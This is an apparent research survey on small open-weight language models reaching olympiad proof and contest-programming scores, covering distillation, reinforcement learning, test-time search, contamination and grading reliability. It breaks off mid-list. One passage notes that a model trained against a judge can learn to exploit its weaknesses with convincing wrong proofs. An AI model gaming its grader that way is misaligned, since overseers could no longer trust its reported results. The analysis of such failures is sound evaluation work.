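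### On-policy distillation

Fine-tuning on Speciale's solutions is already a form of distillation, but the student sees only text that the teacher wrote. It never practises continuing from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher evaluates each token of it. The signal for the token at position *t* is

*a*ₜ = log π_teacher(*y*ₜ | *s*ₜ) − log π_student(*y*ₜ | *s*ₜ)

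where *y*ₜ is the token that the student wrote, *s*ₜ is the prompt plus everything written so far, and π is the probability that each model gives to that token.

Suppose the student gave its token a probability of 30% and the teacher would have given it 60%. The signal is ln 2, or about +0.7, and training makes the token more likely in that position. If the student gave it 20% and the teacher 1%, the signal is about −3.0 and the token becomes less likely. As the student's probabilities approach the teacher's, the signal goes to zero.

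A 50,000-token answer therefore produces 50,000 signals, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning produces one reward for the whole answer. The teacher only has to calculate probabilities for existing text. The software that generates answers and the software that trains the model assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, so Yang and colleagues weight each token by the ratio of the two probabilities and ignore it if the ratio is below 0.5 or above 2.

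The method needs a teacher that is better than the student at the task. NVIDIA used three saved versions, or checkpoints, of the same model as teachers. The mathematics teacher was the checkpoint saved immediately after fine-tuning. The second checkpoint had gone through preference training, and the third came from the first two reinforcement learning stages. All three divide text into the same tokens as the student, so the probabilities are directly comparable.

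The team compared distillation with ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics, starting from a checkpoint that scored 89.9% on the 2025 AIME. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 91.0% in 25 steps, while distillation raised it to 92.0% within 30 steps, matching the teacher. The finished model scores 92.4%.

The model therefore scored about as well on this test after fine-tuning as it did at the end of training. Most of its mathematical ability seems to have come from imitating larger models, and the later stages added other skills while distillation preserved the mathematics. However, AIME problems require only final answers, and scores near the maximum leave little room for improvement. Yang and colleagues give no proof scores for the separate stages, so a later stage such as programming could have improved the model's proofs without affecting its AIME score.

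### Cascade 2's search and proof scores

For the IMO, NVIDIA used the search from DeepSeekMath-V2 with a smaller budget. For each problem, Cascade 2 writes 128 proofs and checks each one 64 times. It keeps the 32 best, pairs each with eight critiques, starting with the most negative, and writes four new versions of each. The process stops after eight rounds, or earlier if a proof's average grade reaches 0.99999. One check that finds a minor error lowers the average to 0.992, so a proof has to pass all 64 checks to end the process early.

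The first round takes 8,192 checks. Eight full rounds would involve about 1,000 proofs and 65,000 checks, roughly an eighth of the maximum in DeepSeek's published search. Using this method, Cascade 2 received full marks on the first five IMO problems and none on the sixth.

Yang and colleagues did not publish an IMO score for single answers, so we don't know how much the search contributed to those 35 points. Part of the effect is visible in their results on the advanced half of IMO-ProofBench, where the score rose from 40.7% after the first round to 53.4% after the fifth. The first-round score probably already benefits from the search, since the model can choose among many proofs it has checked. Li and colleagues tested Cascade 2 with direct answers and measured 28.6%. They used a different grader, so the comparison is inexact, but the search may have nearly doubled the score.

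| System | Total and active parameters | ProofBench Advanced (%) | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia | not public | 91.9 | human experts |
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO 2025 version) | not public | 65.7 | human experts |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | 671B-A37B | 61.9 | human experts |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | 671B-A37B | 57.7 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | 30B-A3B | 53.4 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale |

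Under the same grader, Cascade 2 scored 4.3 points lower than a model 22 times its size. Each of the 30 advanced problems is worth 3.3 points, so the gap is a little more than one problem. The gap was larger on the basic half, 92.5% to 99.5%. To save compute, however, NVIDIA limited the search on all the basic problems and 11 of the advanced ones to 32 proofs per problem, 16 checks per proof and two rounds. A full search might have narrowed both gaps.

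In March 2026 a small open-weight model scored close to the best large open-weight prover of the previous November, but 38 points below the best closed system, Aletheia. Aletheia, Google's agent for mathematical research, runs a similar cycle of generating, verifying and revising on top of Gemini Deep Think.

### SU-01: a shorter training process

SU-01 starts from P1-30B-A3B, which many of the same researchers had already post-trained for physics olympiads. P1 was good at finding answers but bad at writing proofs. It scored 69% on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad problems with final answers, and 6.2% on the advanced half of ProofBench.

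Li and colleagues fine-tuned P1 on 338,000 examples generated by Speciale, including checks of solutions and repairs of flawed ones. They discarded any response longer than 8,192 tokens and made four passes through the data, for a total of at most 11 billion tokens of responses. That is about a fiftieth of the amount in Cascade 2's fine-tuning. The comparison somewhat understates SU-01's training, because it leaves out the post-training that P1 had already received.

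Fine-tuning a model that has already learned to reason can destroy some of what it knows. To limit this, the team sorted the examples by perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*T*) Σ log π₀(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁…*y*ₜ₋₁))

The sum runs over the *T* tokens of the solution *y* to a problem *x*, and π₀ is the probability under the original model. The perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of one half, and 10 if it gives every token one tenth. Each pass through the data began with the highest-perplexity examples, whose style of reasoning the original model was least likely to produce, and ended with the lowest-perplexity ones.

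In a trial on a different data mixture, fine-tuning lowered the model's AnswerBench score from 69% to 55.8% with the data in reverse-perplexity order, 24.3% in the opposite order and 39.5% in random order. After training in random order, 7.3% of answers reached the length limit, often because the model kept repeating itself, compared with 0.3% after training in reverse-perplexity order. The order seems to make a large difference to how much ability fine-tuning destroys, but one trial is weak evidence for a general rule.

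Reinforcement learning took only 200 steps. The first 96 used 8,967 problems with automatically checkable answers, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For the other 104 steps, the team added proof problems and used DeepSeekMath-V2 to grade everything except physics. It evaluated the entire solution and gave it a 1 only if the argument was valid, rigorous and complete.

Two additions made better use of difficult problems. If fewer than half of the model's eight attempts at a problem succeeded, the team could reuse the failed ones as repair tasks, in which the model had to find the errors and write a corrected solution. These tasks made up about a fifth of the training prompts. If exactly one attempt succeeded, the team stored that proof and trained the model on it again later, until the model solved the problem in half of its attempts.

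Training against a judge can teach a model to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Li and colleagues replaced malformed or highly repetitive responses before they reached the judge. This prevents formatting tricks but doesn't stop the model from writing wrong proofs that look convincing.

The scores after each stage show what each one contributed.

| Stage | AnswerBench (%) | ProofBench Basic (%) | ProofBench Advanced (%) |
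|---|---|---|---|
| P1-30B-A3B | 69.2 | 33.8 | 6.2 |
| After fine-tuning | 59.8 | 57.6 | 14.8 |
| After 96 steps, answers checked | 77.2 | 76.7 | 25.2 |
| After 104 more steps, proofs judged | 77.5 | 77.1 | 38.1 |
| With search at test time | – | 91.0 | 49.5 |

Fine-tuning made the model better at writing proofs but worse at finding answers. The first phase of reinforcement learning improved both. The phase with the proof judge added 13 points on the advanced proofs and almost nothing elsewhere.

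General progress in small models would not have been enough for these results. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model of similar size, scored 78.0% on AnswerBench, slightly more than SU-01, but in the same evaluation it scored only 7.1% on the advanced proofs. A model that is very good at finding olympiad answers can still fail at most of the proofs, and apparently needs training aimed at proofs to do well on both.

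The whole process also needed little hardware by the standards of large AI companies. Fine-tuning ran on eight graphics processors and reinforcement learning on 64, with another 32 for the judge.

### Bronze from one answer, gold with a search

For the olympiads, SU-01 uses Huang and Yang's loop, which works on one proof at a time and accepts it once it passes five checks in a row. A run fails after ten rejections in a row or 30 cycles of checking and revising, and each problem gets at most ten runs. The loop uses no theorem prover, symbolic solver or code execution, according to the model's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Users can download the weights from that page, which also links to the loop's code.

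Li and colleagues tested the model on two contests, with and without this loop. The second contest, the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), also has six proof problems worth seven points each.

| | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025, direct answers | 1 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 | **21** |
| IMO 2025, with search | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | **35** |
| USAMO 2026, direct answers | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 1 | **15** |
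| USAMO 2026, with search | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | **35** |

Without the search, SU-01 reached the bronze range in both contests. With it, the model scored 35 in both, which met the gold cutoff at the IMO and was ten points above the cutoff of 25 at the USAMO. This test-time scaling added 14 of the 35 points at the IMO (40%) and 20 of the 35 at the USAMO (57%). Among the 340 human competitors at the USAMO, the median score was 6 and the highest was 35.

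Most of the gain came from problems on which the direct answer had earned one point or none. At the IMO, problems 1 and 3 contributed 12 of the 14 additional points, and the other two points came from completing nearly finished solutions to problems 4 and 5. The search had no effect on IMO problem 6 or USAMO problem 2, which the model never solved. Li and colleagues attribute the first failure to an invalid simplification and the second to gaps in a long argument about strategy. They found the model strongest on problems it could translate into coordinates, complex numbers or another formal system.

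The search's exact contribution is uncertain because an automatic grader scored the direct answers, while human experts scored the search results. If the automatic scores were too high, the search added more than 14 and 20 points. The direct scores also appear to come from a single answer per problem, so another sample could have scored higher or lower.

Even so, 21 points from direct answers is a high score for a model of this size. In MathArena's 2025 test of the same problems, GPT-5 averaged 16 points after choosing the best of 32 proofs. The problems were new when GPT-5 attempted them, and different people graded its proofs, so the comparison doesn't show that SU-01 is the better prover. It does suggest that the small models had improved considerably even without search.

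The search takes a lot of compute. On the USAMO problems, the median first draft was 106,000 tokens long, the median revision 83,000 and the median check 28,700. At those lengths, one draft, one revision and five successful checks take about 330,000 tokens, three times as many as a direct answer. Ten runs of 30 cycles would take more than 30 million. In physics, SU-01 passed the gold cutoffs for the 2024 and 2025 international olympiads without any search, and adding the search raised its score by less than two points each time.

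### Were the problems already in the training data?

The 2025 IMO problems and their solutions had been online for months when both teams trained their models. Speciale, the model that generated much of the training material, was also released after the contest. Both teams drew problems from Art of Problem Solving, where contest problems and solutions are common. Li and colleagues filtered contaminated problems out of their data. Yang and colleagues took their mathematics problems mainly from existing NVIDIA collections and don't mention filtering these themselves.

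The results don't look like simple recall. Both models failed problem 6, although its solutions were as public as those to the other problems. SU-01 also needed its search to solve two of the easier problems. But a model might remember the main idea of a solution without being able to reproduce the proof, and a search could then fill in the details.

SU-01 also scored 35 on the 2026 USAMO, which is better evidence. P1, Speciale and DeepSeekMath-V2 all date from 2025, so they can't have learned from that contest. Its problems could have reached SU-01 only through the data that Li and colleagues collected for the model itself, which they filtered. Contamination is still a good reason to distrust the exact IMO score, but it is unlikely to explain the model's ability to write olympiad proofs.

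The closest equivalent for Cascade 2 is the AIME, which checks only final answers. The model scored 92.4% on the 2025 edition and 90.9% on the 2026 edition, a small drop that gives little sign of memorisation. Cascade 2 had no comparable result on new proof problems when NVIDIA released it.

### Who graded the proofs

Both models scored exactly 35 points, the cutoff for gold at the 2025 IMO. One point less would have meant silver, and it is easy to imagine a grader deducting a point from Cascade 2.

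A 2015 IMO gold medallist who co-wrote Yang and colleagues' paper graded most of the model's solutions. In his published notes, he points out several small faults, including a logical slip in the solution to problem 3 and parts of the solution to problem 5 that read like a draft in which the model is still thinking. He gave both solutions full marks. Official coordinators might have done the same, but unlike him, they had no connection with NVIDIA.

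He did not grade problem 2, a geometry problem that Cascade 2 solved with several pages of coordinate algebra. NVIDIA thought the intermediate steps were too hard for a person to verify, so it had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 grade the proof, using a reference solution, a marking scheme and instructions to be extremely strict. GPT-5.4 gave it 7 out of 7. Without those points, Cascade 2 would have scored 28, the minimum for silver.

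Model graders sometimes give too much credit. When Moshkov and colleagues entered the 2026 IMO, their model graders estimated about 32 points, but the official graders awarded 30. Two different grading systems had been too generous on the same two problems, so adding a second model is not a reliable safeguard. GPT-5.4, however, had a reference solution, which made its task easier, and Cascade 2's proof is public, so anyone can check its algebra with suitable software. SU-01 also solved problem 2 with coordinates, and human experts gave that solution full marks. This makes Cascade 2's success plausible but doesn't confirm that its proof is correct.

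SU-01's grading was more careful. Three olympiad gold medallists marked each solution independently, and the lowest of the three marks counted. At the USAMO, the model also scored so far above the cutoff that losing a few points would not have changed its medal. The doubts about grading weaken Cascade 2's claim to a gold medal much more than they weaken the claim that a 30B-A3B model can solve most of an olympiad paper.

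The ProofBench comparison has a different weakness. Speciale graded Cascade 2's proofs and had also written the proofs that Cascade 2 trained on, so it may give higher marks to arguments in its own style. DeepSeekMath-V2 could benefit too, because DeepSeek trained Speciale with DeepSeekMath-V2's data and reward method. NVIDIA chose the strict scoring rule because it brought DeepSeekMath-V2's score close to the marks given by Shao and colleagues' own human experts. Nobody has published a similar comparison with human marks for Cascade 2's ProofBench answers. The four-point gap between the two models could therefore be several points too small or too large. The gap to Aletheia is much too wide for this to matter, because the biggest discrepancy between machine and human grading in NVIDIA's comparison was 12 points.

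### Dependence on a large teacher

Both small models learned to write proofs from Speciale, which has 671 billion parameters. SU-01 also needed DeepSeekMath-V2, a model of the same size, as its judge. Cascade 2's on-policy distillation used only its own checkpoints as teachers, but the mathematics teacher had just finished training on Speciale's solutions. Larger models also use such teachers. For example, Moshkov and colleagues fine-tuned one of their 550B-A55B models on proofs by DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

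These results therefore give no evidence that a 30B-A3B model could have reached this level without a much larger one, and they don't show how a small model could surpass the best large models. If the developers of large models stopped publishing weights and restricted the use of their outputs, training small models this way would become much harder.

However, Cascade 2 and SU-01 needed Speciale only for training. Someone who downloads either model can run it without Speciale, and the small model does all the generating and checking in its own search.

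Li and colleagues compared direct answers from the two small models and their teacher, Speciale, on ProofBench under a single grader. On the basic half, Speciale scored 77.6% and both small models scored 77.1%. On the advanced half, Speciale scored 34.3%, Cascade 2 28.6% and SU-01 38.1%. These last scores differ by the equivalent of one to three problems out of 30, too few to rank the three models with confidence. Within that uncertainty, the small models wrote proofs about as well as Speciale with less than a twentieth of its parameters, and the first of them appeared less than four months after Speciale's release.

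## July 2026: the test on new mathematics problems

The 2026 IMO took place in July, after the release of both SU-01 and Cascade 2, so its six problems could not have been in either model's training data. Nobody appears to have published either model's score on them. The available results cover a general-purpose model of about the same size, several much larger open-weight models and the best closed ones.

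The gold cutoff was 29 points, six fewer than in 2025. Four complete solutions are worth 28 points, so a contestant with four needed one more point from the other two problems for gold. Problems 2, 3 and 6 were the hardest. The IMO's *Team Score Distribution* shows that the six members of the US team, which placed second, lost 41 of 126 points on these problems and 4 of 126 on problems 1, 4 and 5.

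### Cline's test of eight models

*DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026) reports a test by Cline, a company that makes an AI coding tool. Each model received a problem and an instruction to submit its strongest complete solution. Its only tool was for submitting the solution, and there was no loop for generating, verifying and refining solutions.

| Model | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | Total | Cost of best run |
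|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | **42** | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | **41** | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 | **35** | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 2 | **30** | $0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 3 | **30** | $0.48 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 7 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 4 | **30** | $1.07 |
| GLM 5.2 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 | **21** | $2.39 |
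| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 7 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | **16** | $0.23 |

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the only model in the test with 3 billion active parameters, missed gold by 13 points and matched the median human contestant's total. The smallest model to pass the gold cutoff was DeepSeek V4 Flash, a 284B-A13B model. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights take up 142 GB, more than nine times as much as a 30B-A3B model's and far too much for a gaming graphics card.

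Qwen's score is weak evidence about SU-01 or Cascade 2 because, unlike them, Qwen is a general-purpose model without special training on proofs, and it ran without a search. SU-01 had reached only the bronze range without a search. The result still suggests that general progress had not been enough to bring a model of Qwen's size to gold-level proofs by July 2026.

The scores are also higher than a single run would have given, because Cline made several attempts with every model and kept the best mark on each problem. A model that completely solves each of four problems half the time would average 14 points on them in one run, but about 26 if the evaluator kept the best of four attempts at each. IMO contestants can't submit several solutions to a problem and keep the best mark. The prices are also too low, because they cover only the best run.

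GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 graded each proof with the name of the model that wrote it withheld, and Gemini 3.1 Pro settled disagreements. The graders had a marking scheme and reference solutions, which should have made their marks more accurate. But keeping the highest of several marks also favours attempts that a grader has marked too generously.

This matters most for the three models with 30 points. Each solved only problems 1, 4 and 5 completely, for 21 points, and earned the other nine as partial credit on the hard problems. If the graders were too generous by two points per model, correct grading would put all three below gold.

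### NVIDIA's official entry

The official graders did mark one open-weight system. Moshkov and colleagues entered the contest with three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active for each token: the general release, a version fine-tuned on proofs, and a version trained on proofs with reinforcement learning. The system worked in ordinary language, without tools or internet access.

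For each problem, each version wrote 16 proofs in response to each of eight prompts, for a total of 384 proofs across all versions. The prompts suggested different strategies, such as splitting the problem into lemmas or looking for counterexamples. The two proof-trained versions then judged every proof eight times each, and the system accepted a proof only if it was judged complete and correct all 16 times. If none passed, the system used up to 16 of the best proofs and their critiques to produce 192 revised proofs. It could repeat this for up to eight rounds in total. The system then chose between the remaining candidates using a final panel of 48 judgements.

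Using several versions helped more than sampling one version more often. On 30 development problems, NVIDIA doubled the reinforcement-learning version's first-round attempts from 128 to 256. The total score of the top-ranked proofs, as graded by a jury of other companies' models, rose from 135 to 139 out of 210. When NVIDIA instead added 64 attempts from the fine-tuned version, which used about the same number of tokens, the score rose to 159. Each version could solve problems that the other rarely solved, even with extra samples.

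At the IMO, the system solved four problems completely and earned one point each on the other two, problems 3 and 6. Its total of 30 was one point above the gold cutoff.

| Problem | Points | Tokens until the submitted proof (millions) | All tokens (millions) | All GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 218 | 459 |
| 2 | 7 | 227 | 318 | 670 |
| 3 | 1 | 106 | 641 | 1,388 |
| 4 | 7 | 20 | 231 | 487 |
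| 5 | 7 | 36 | 253 | 534 |
| 6 | 1 | 312 | 650 | 1,246 |
| **Total** | **30** | **707** | **2,310** | **4,785** |

A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor, in this case an NVIDIA GB200 data-centre chip. The total equals about 530 of these chips running throughout both 4.5-hour sessions. The score required less than a third of the total, because the system had written all six submitted proofs within the first 1,464 GPU-hours. It spent the rest finishing rounds that had already started and trying to improve its answers to problems 3 and 6.

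NVIDIA let the search continue past the deadline, and after almost eight and a half hours it found a better proof for problem 6. Independent mathematicians gave this proof 4 out of 7, which would have raised the total to 33. The extra time did not improve the result on problem 3.

NVIDIA has published the weights, but few people can run them. For the reinforcement-learning version, *Nemotron-3-Labs-Ultra-Math-RL*, NVIDIA recommends on the model page at least eight B200 chips, with about 1.5 terabytes of memory in total. If these chips ran as fast as those used in the contest, one eight-chip machine would need about 25 days to repeat the whole run.

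### Where model graders were too generous

During the contest, the system's own verifier estimated its score at about 32 points. Afterwards, three models from other companies (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) graded the proofs as a jury and reached about the same total. If the jury's three marks for a proof were within two points of each other, the lowest counted. Otherwise, all three models graded the proof again after reading one another's assessments, and the lowest new mark counted. Even with these cautious rules, the estimate was two points too high.

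The models gave more points than the official graders only on problems 3 and 6, about four points where the official graders gave two. The other four proofs, which had passed all 16 of the system's own checks, also received full marks from the official graders. Neither the verifier nor the jury had the official marking scheme, so they may have given points for steps that earn none under it.

The models correctly identified which of these six proofs were complete but misjudged how much the incomplete ones were worth, so there is reason to trust complete solutions in Cline's results more than partial credit. Kimi K3's gold is fairly safe because it has four complete solutions and a margin of six points. The golds of DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiMo V2.5 Pro are less safe, although Cline's graders did have a marking scheme. Generous marking can't explain why Qwen missed gold, because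 correcting for it would lower Qwen's score.

Models also sometimes accept wrong proofs. On the development problems, NVIDIA's panel unanimously accepted 25 proofs. The jury gave full marks to 23 of them, 6 points to another for a minor omission, and 0 to the last. That proof relied on a false claim about symmetry, and a counterexample refuted its final answer. Each of the three versions of Nemotron had judged it eight times and given it full marks every time. Models from other companies caught the error, so a mixed jury is better than repeated checks by one family of models, although it was not enough at the IMO.

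A stricter rule accepts fewer incorrect proofs but also rejects many correct ones. NVIDIA compared different thresholds for its 16 judgements in an audit of 300 proofs, chosen to include many difficult cases, using the jury's marks as the standard.

| Judgements that must give full marks | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 16 | 1% | 81% |
| 14 of 16 | 17% | 59% |
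| 12 of 16 | 25% | 31% |

NVIDIA chose the strictest rule because accepting a wrong proof ends the search, while a correct proof that is rejected stays in the pool and can still be revised or submitted. The audit can't reveal errors that the jury shares with the verifier, so the true rate of false acceptances may be higher than 1%.

Human marks vary too. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO and had two experts grade the resulting 48 proofs. The experts gave the same mark on 58% of the proofs and were within one point on 85%. None of the 20 models in the study agreed with the experts as well as the experts agreed with each other. A gold by one point is therefore a narrow result even with human graders, though official IMO marks are the best available standard.

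### How much the harness changes a score

A harness is the software around a model, including the prompts, the tools, and the rules for when to check, retry or stop. Huang and Yang had already shown with the 2025 problems that a good harness could more than double a model's score. Two studies found large effects with the 2026 problems as well.

In *AutoFyn Technical Report*, Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues (2026) compared each model's performance in its own company's coding agent with its performance in AutoFyn, a harness they built. AutoFyn works in rounds. Each round starts a new session with only saved notes and files, so the model doesn't have to work through an ever-longer transcript. Separate agents explore approaches, plan a proof, write it and review it. The system also searches small cases for counterexamples and checks calculations with algebra software. These checks can show that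 a step is wrong but not that the whole proof is right.

| Model | Company's own agent | AutoFyn | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.0 | 42.0 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.0 | 34.7 | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 23.3 | 29.7 | 6.3 |
| GLM 5.2 | 20.7 | 32.0 | 11.3 |

GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, went from well below the gold cutoff to three points above it with no change to its parameters. The scores of the bottom three models are averages of three runs, so they don't depend on picking the best attempt. The grading was also stricter than Cline's. A proof with an essential step missing received no points, a leading model other than the one that wrote the proof audited every run, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits.

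Neither harness enabled any of the three weaker models to solve problem 3 in a total of 18 runs.

*Humanize Olympiad Agents* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) used a harness in which one agent writes a proof and another reviews it without seeing the first agent's reasoning. The writer can also look up lemmas from earlier proofs. All proofs are in the formal language Lean, and a problem counts as solved only if Lean accepts a proof of the correct statement, so partial credit and generous graders can't inflate the results. For comparison, the same models worked towards the same goal in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

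| Model | Total parameters | Solved in Codex | Solved in the new harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not public | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 744 billion | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

Kimi K3, an open-weight model, reached full marks, matching the best closed models on this contest. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained nothing from the harness, so a harness that helps one model may not help another. DeepSeek V4 Pro's four machine-checked solutions would be worth 28 points, one short of gold, while Cline's graders gave it 30, so it is unclear whether the model reached gold.

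Neither study shows which part of its harness produced the gains. Hasan and colleagues compared systems that differed in running time, tools and number of agents, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their longer runs used more computing than the baseline. Some of the improvement may come from using more computing on each problem. Both teams were also testing their own software.

The size of the effect matters for open-weight models, whatever its cause. A score measured on release day can understate what the same weights will achieve later, because anyone who has downloaded them can run them in a better harness without further training.

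### The missing test of a small model

The nearest thing to a test of a small model with a full search is Leang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Magenta*, who report that K2-Horizon-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, solved all six problems. It did so with much larger helpers:

1. K2-Horizon-7B writes a solution in ordinary language.
2. A 32-billion-parameter model translates the problem and the proposed answer into a Lean statement.
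3. DeepSeek V4 Flash judges whether this statement matches the original problem.
4. Leanstral, a 119B-A6B model trained for Lean, turns the small model's solution into a formal proof.
5. If Lean rejects the proof, DeepSeek V4 Flash decides whether the mathematics or only the Lean code is at fault. Mathematical errors go back to K2-Horizon-7B, along with the failed proof and Lean's error message.
6. Once Lean accepts a proof, a 375-billion-parameter model checks whether the written solution and the formal proof support the same conclusion.

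The judge in step 3 is essential because Lean can confirm only that a proof establishes the statement it was given. When Leang and colleagues removed the judge in a test on the 2026 AIME, 45.5% of the problems with an accepted proof had a wrong answer, compared with none when the judge was included.

On the IMO problems, K2-Horizon-7B needed an average of 5.7 rounds of correction. When the team replaced the feedback with 8 to 16 independent attempts per problem, the system solved only one of the six. The small model could find the solutions, but apparently only with outside feedback on its errors.

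The five models together have about 817 billion parameters, which would need more than 400 GB at 4 bits per parameter. Leanstral had instructions to follow the small model's argument and not to repair its mathematics, but the team still found gaps between the written solutions and the formal proofs, so Leanstral may have done some of the mathematical work. In the SU-01 and Cascade 2 searches, by contrast, the small model has to find its own errors.

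No one seems to have published 2026 IMO results for a model of about 30 billion total parameters that searches for, checks and revises its own proofs. MathArena, a project by Balunovic and colleagues, tested models on the 2025 IMO but does not appear to have published results for 2026. SU-01's 35 points on the 2026 USAMO remain the best evidence that a small model's ability to write gold-level proofs carries over to new problems.

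The missing test of SU-01 and Cascade 2 would still be valid, because their published weights date from before the contest. It would also take little computing. If SU-01 used its entire search budget on all six problems, with answers as long as those on the USAMO, it would generate about 200 million tokens, less than a tenth of the number in NVIDIA's official run. SU-01 also uses 3 billion parameters per token instead of 55 billion, so the whole test would take roughly half a percent of the computing used in NVIDIA's run, plus a few human graders.

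## 2026: contest programming at 30 to 550 billion parameters

The effect of model size is easier to measure in contest programming than in olympiad proofs, because the scores don't depend on a grader's judgement and developers have tested models of several sizes under the same conditions. The most useful results from 2026 come from a family of general-purpose models in three sizes and two specialised NVIDIA models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters.

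### One model family at three sizes

Yang and colleagues' report on Nemotron-Cascade 2 lists the percentage of problems that each of three versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 solved with a single answer.

| | 35B-A3B | 122B-A10B | 397B-A17B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 74.6 | 78.9 | 83.6 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, early 2025, easy | 84.6 | 87.6 | 89.3 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, early 2025, medium | 25.6 | 35.6 | 44.4 |
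| LiveCodeBench Pro, early 2025, hard | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, second quarter, easy | 81.1 | 84.3 | 88.1 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, second quarter, medium | 17.8 | 24.2 | 31.4 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, second quarter, hard | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The difficulty levels follow Codeforces ratings. A contestant whose rating equals a problem's rating has a 50% chance of solving it (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025, *LiveCodeBench Pro*). Easy problems are rated up to 2,000, medium problems from 2,000 to 3,000, and hard problems above 3,000. More than 99.9% of contestants fail to solve the hard problems.

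On the easy problems from the second quarter, the largest version leads the smallest by 7 percentage points. On the medium ones it leads by almost 14 and solves nearly twice as many. The lead is smaller on the easy problems partly because scores close to 90% leave little room for a gap. But the lead is also smaller there when measured by the odds, the ratio of solved to unsolved problems. The largest version's odds are 1.7 times the smallest version's on the easy problems and 2.1 times on the medium ones. For the early 2025 problems, the figures are 1.5 and 2.3.

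All three versions score zero on the hard problems, so those problems can't help compare them. Nearly every other open-weight model that Yang and colleagues list also scores zero, including DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The only exceptions are gpt-oss-120b and Cascade 2, which each score 0.7% on the early 2025 set. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 17 hard problems and eight attempts at each, so 0.7% would be one success in 136 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 23.1% of the hard problems from the second quarter, which would be three out of 13.

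These results date from March 2026, and closed systems have since gone much further. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that a system of many cooperating agents built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 218 of 222 Codeforces problems. It therefore solved at least 22 of the 26 problems with estimated ratings of 3,400 or more. When it couldn't run programs while working, it solved 213 of the 222. The problems came from past contests, so the model may have seen some of the solutions.

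Harder problems also separate strong models from one another. *BenchEvolver* (2026) describes a method for making LiveCodeBench problems harder. The tested models' average success rate fell from 87.0% to 45.7% on the hard variants, partly because the developers kept only variants that passed a difficulty filter. On the final set of 91 problems, GPT-5.5 solved 62.6% and the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 27.5%.

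The effect of size also depends on the programming language. *Multi-LCB* (2026) reports LiveCodeBench results in twelve languages. gpt-oss-120b beats gpt-oss-20b by 3.4 points in Python, but by 11.2 in Scala, which far fewer people use. Similarly, the 235B-A22B version of Alibaba's older Qwen3 leads the 30B-A3B version by 8.5 points in Python and 18.5 in Scala. The Qwen3 gap in Ruby is slightly smaller than in Python, but a comparison in Python or C++ alone probably still makes small models look better than they are.

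Post-training can matter more than these differences in size. Nemotron 3 Nano and Cascade 2 differ only in post-training, but when Yang and colleagues tested them on the medium problems from the second quarter, Nano scored 3.5% and Cascade 2 scored 27.6%. This 24-point gain is larger than the gap between the smallest and largest Qwen3.5, which differ elevenfold in total parameters. When Cascade 2 could run Python up to 100 times per problem, its score rose to 36.8%, above the 31.4% that the largest Qwen3.5 reached without tools.

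### Gold at the 2025 IOI with open-weight models

The first gold-medal score by an open-weight model at the IOI came from gpt-oss-120b in October 2025. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, had it write 5,000 programs for each of the contest's 39 subtasks. Their method, GenCluster, then had to choose at most 50 submissions per problem:

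1. The model writes programs that generate test inputs, and other programs that check whether those inputs follow the rules of the subtask. An input needs the approval of at least 75% of the checkers.
2. All candidate programs run on 100 such inputs. Programs with identical outputs form a cluster.
3. The model compares clusters in pairs, using the program with the longest reasoning to represent each one. Every cluster plays ten matches, and the number of wins decides the ranking.
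4. The system submits programs from the highest-ranked clusters in turn, starting with the last subtask, which is usually the hardest.

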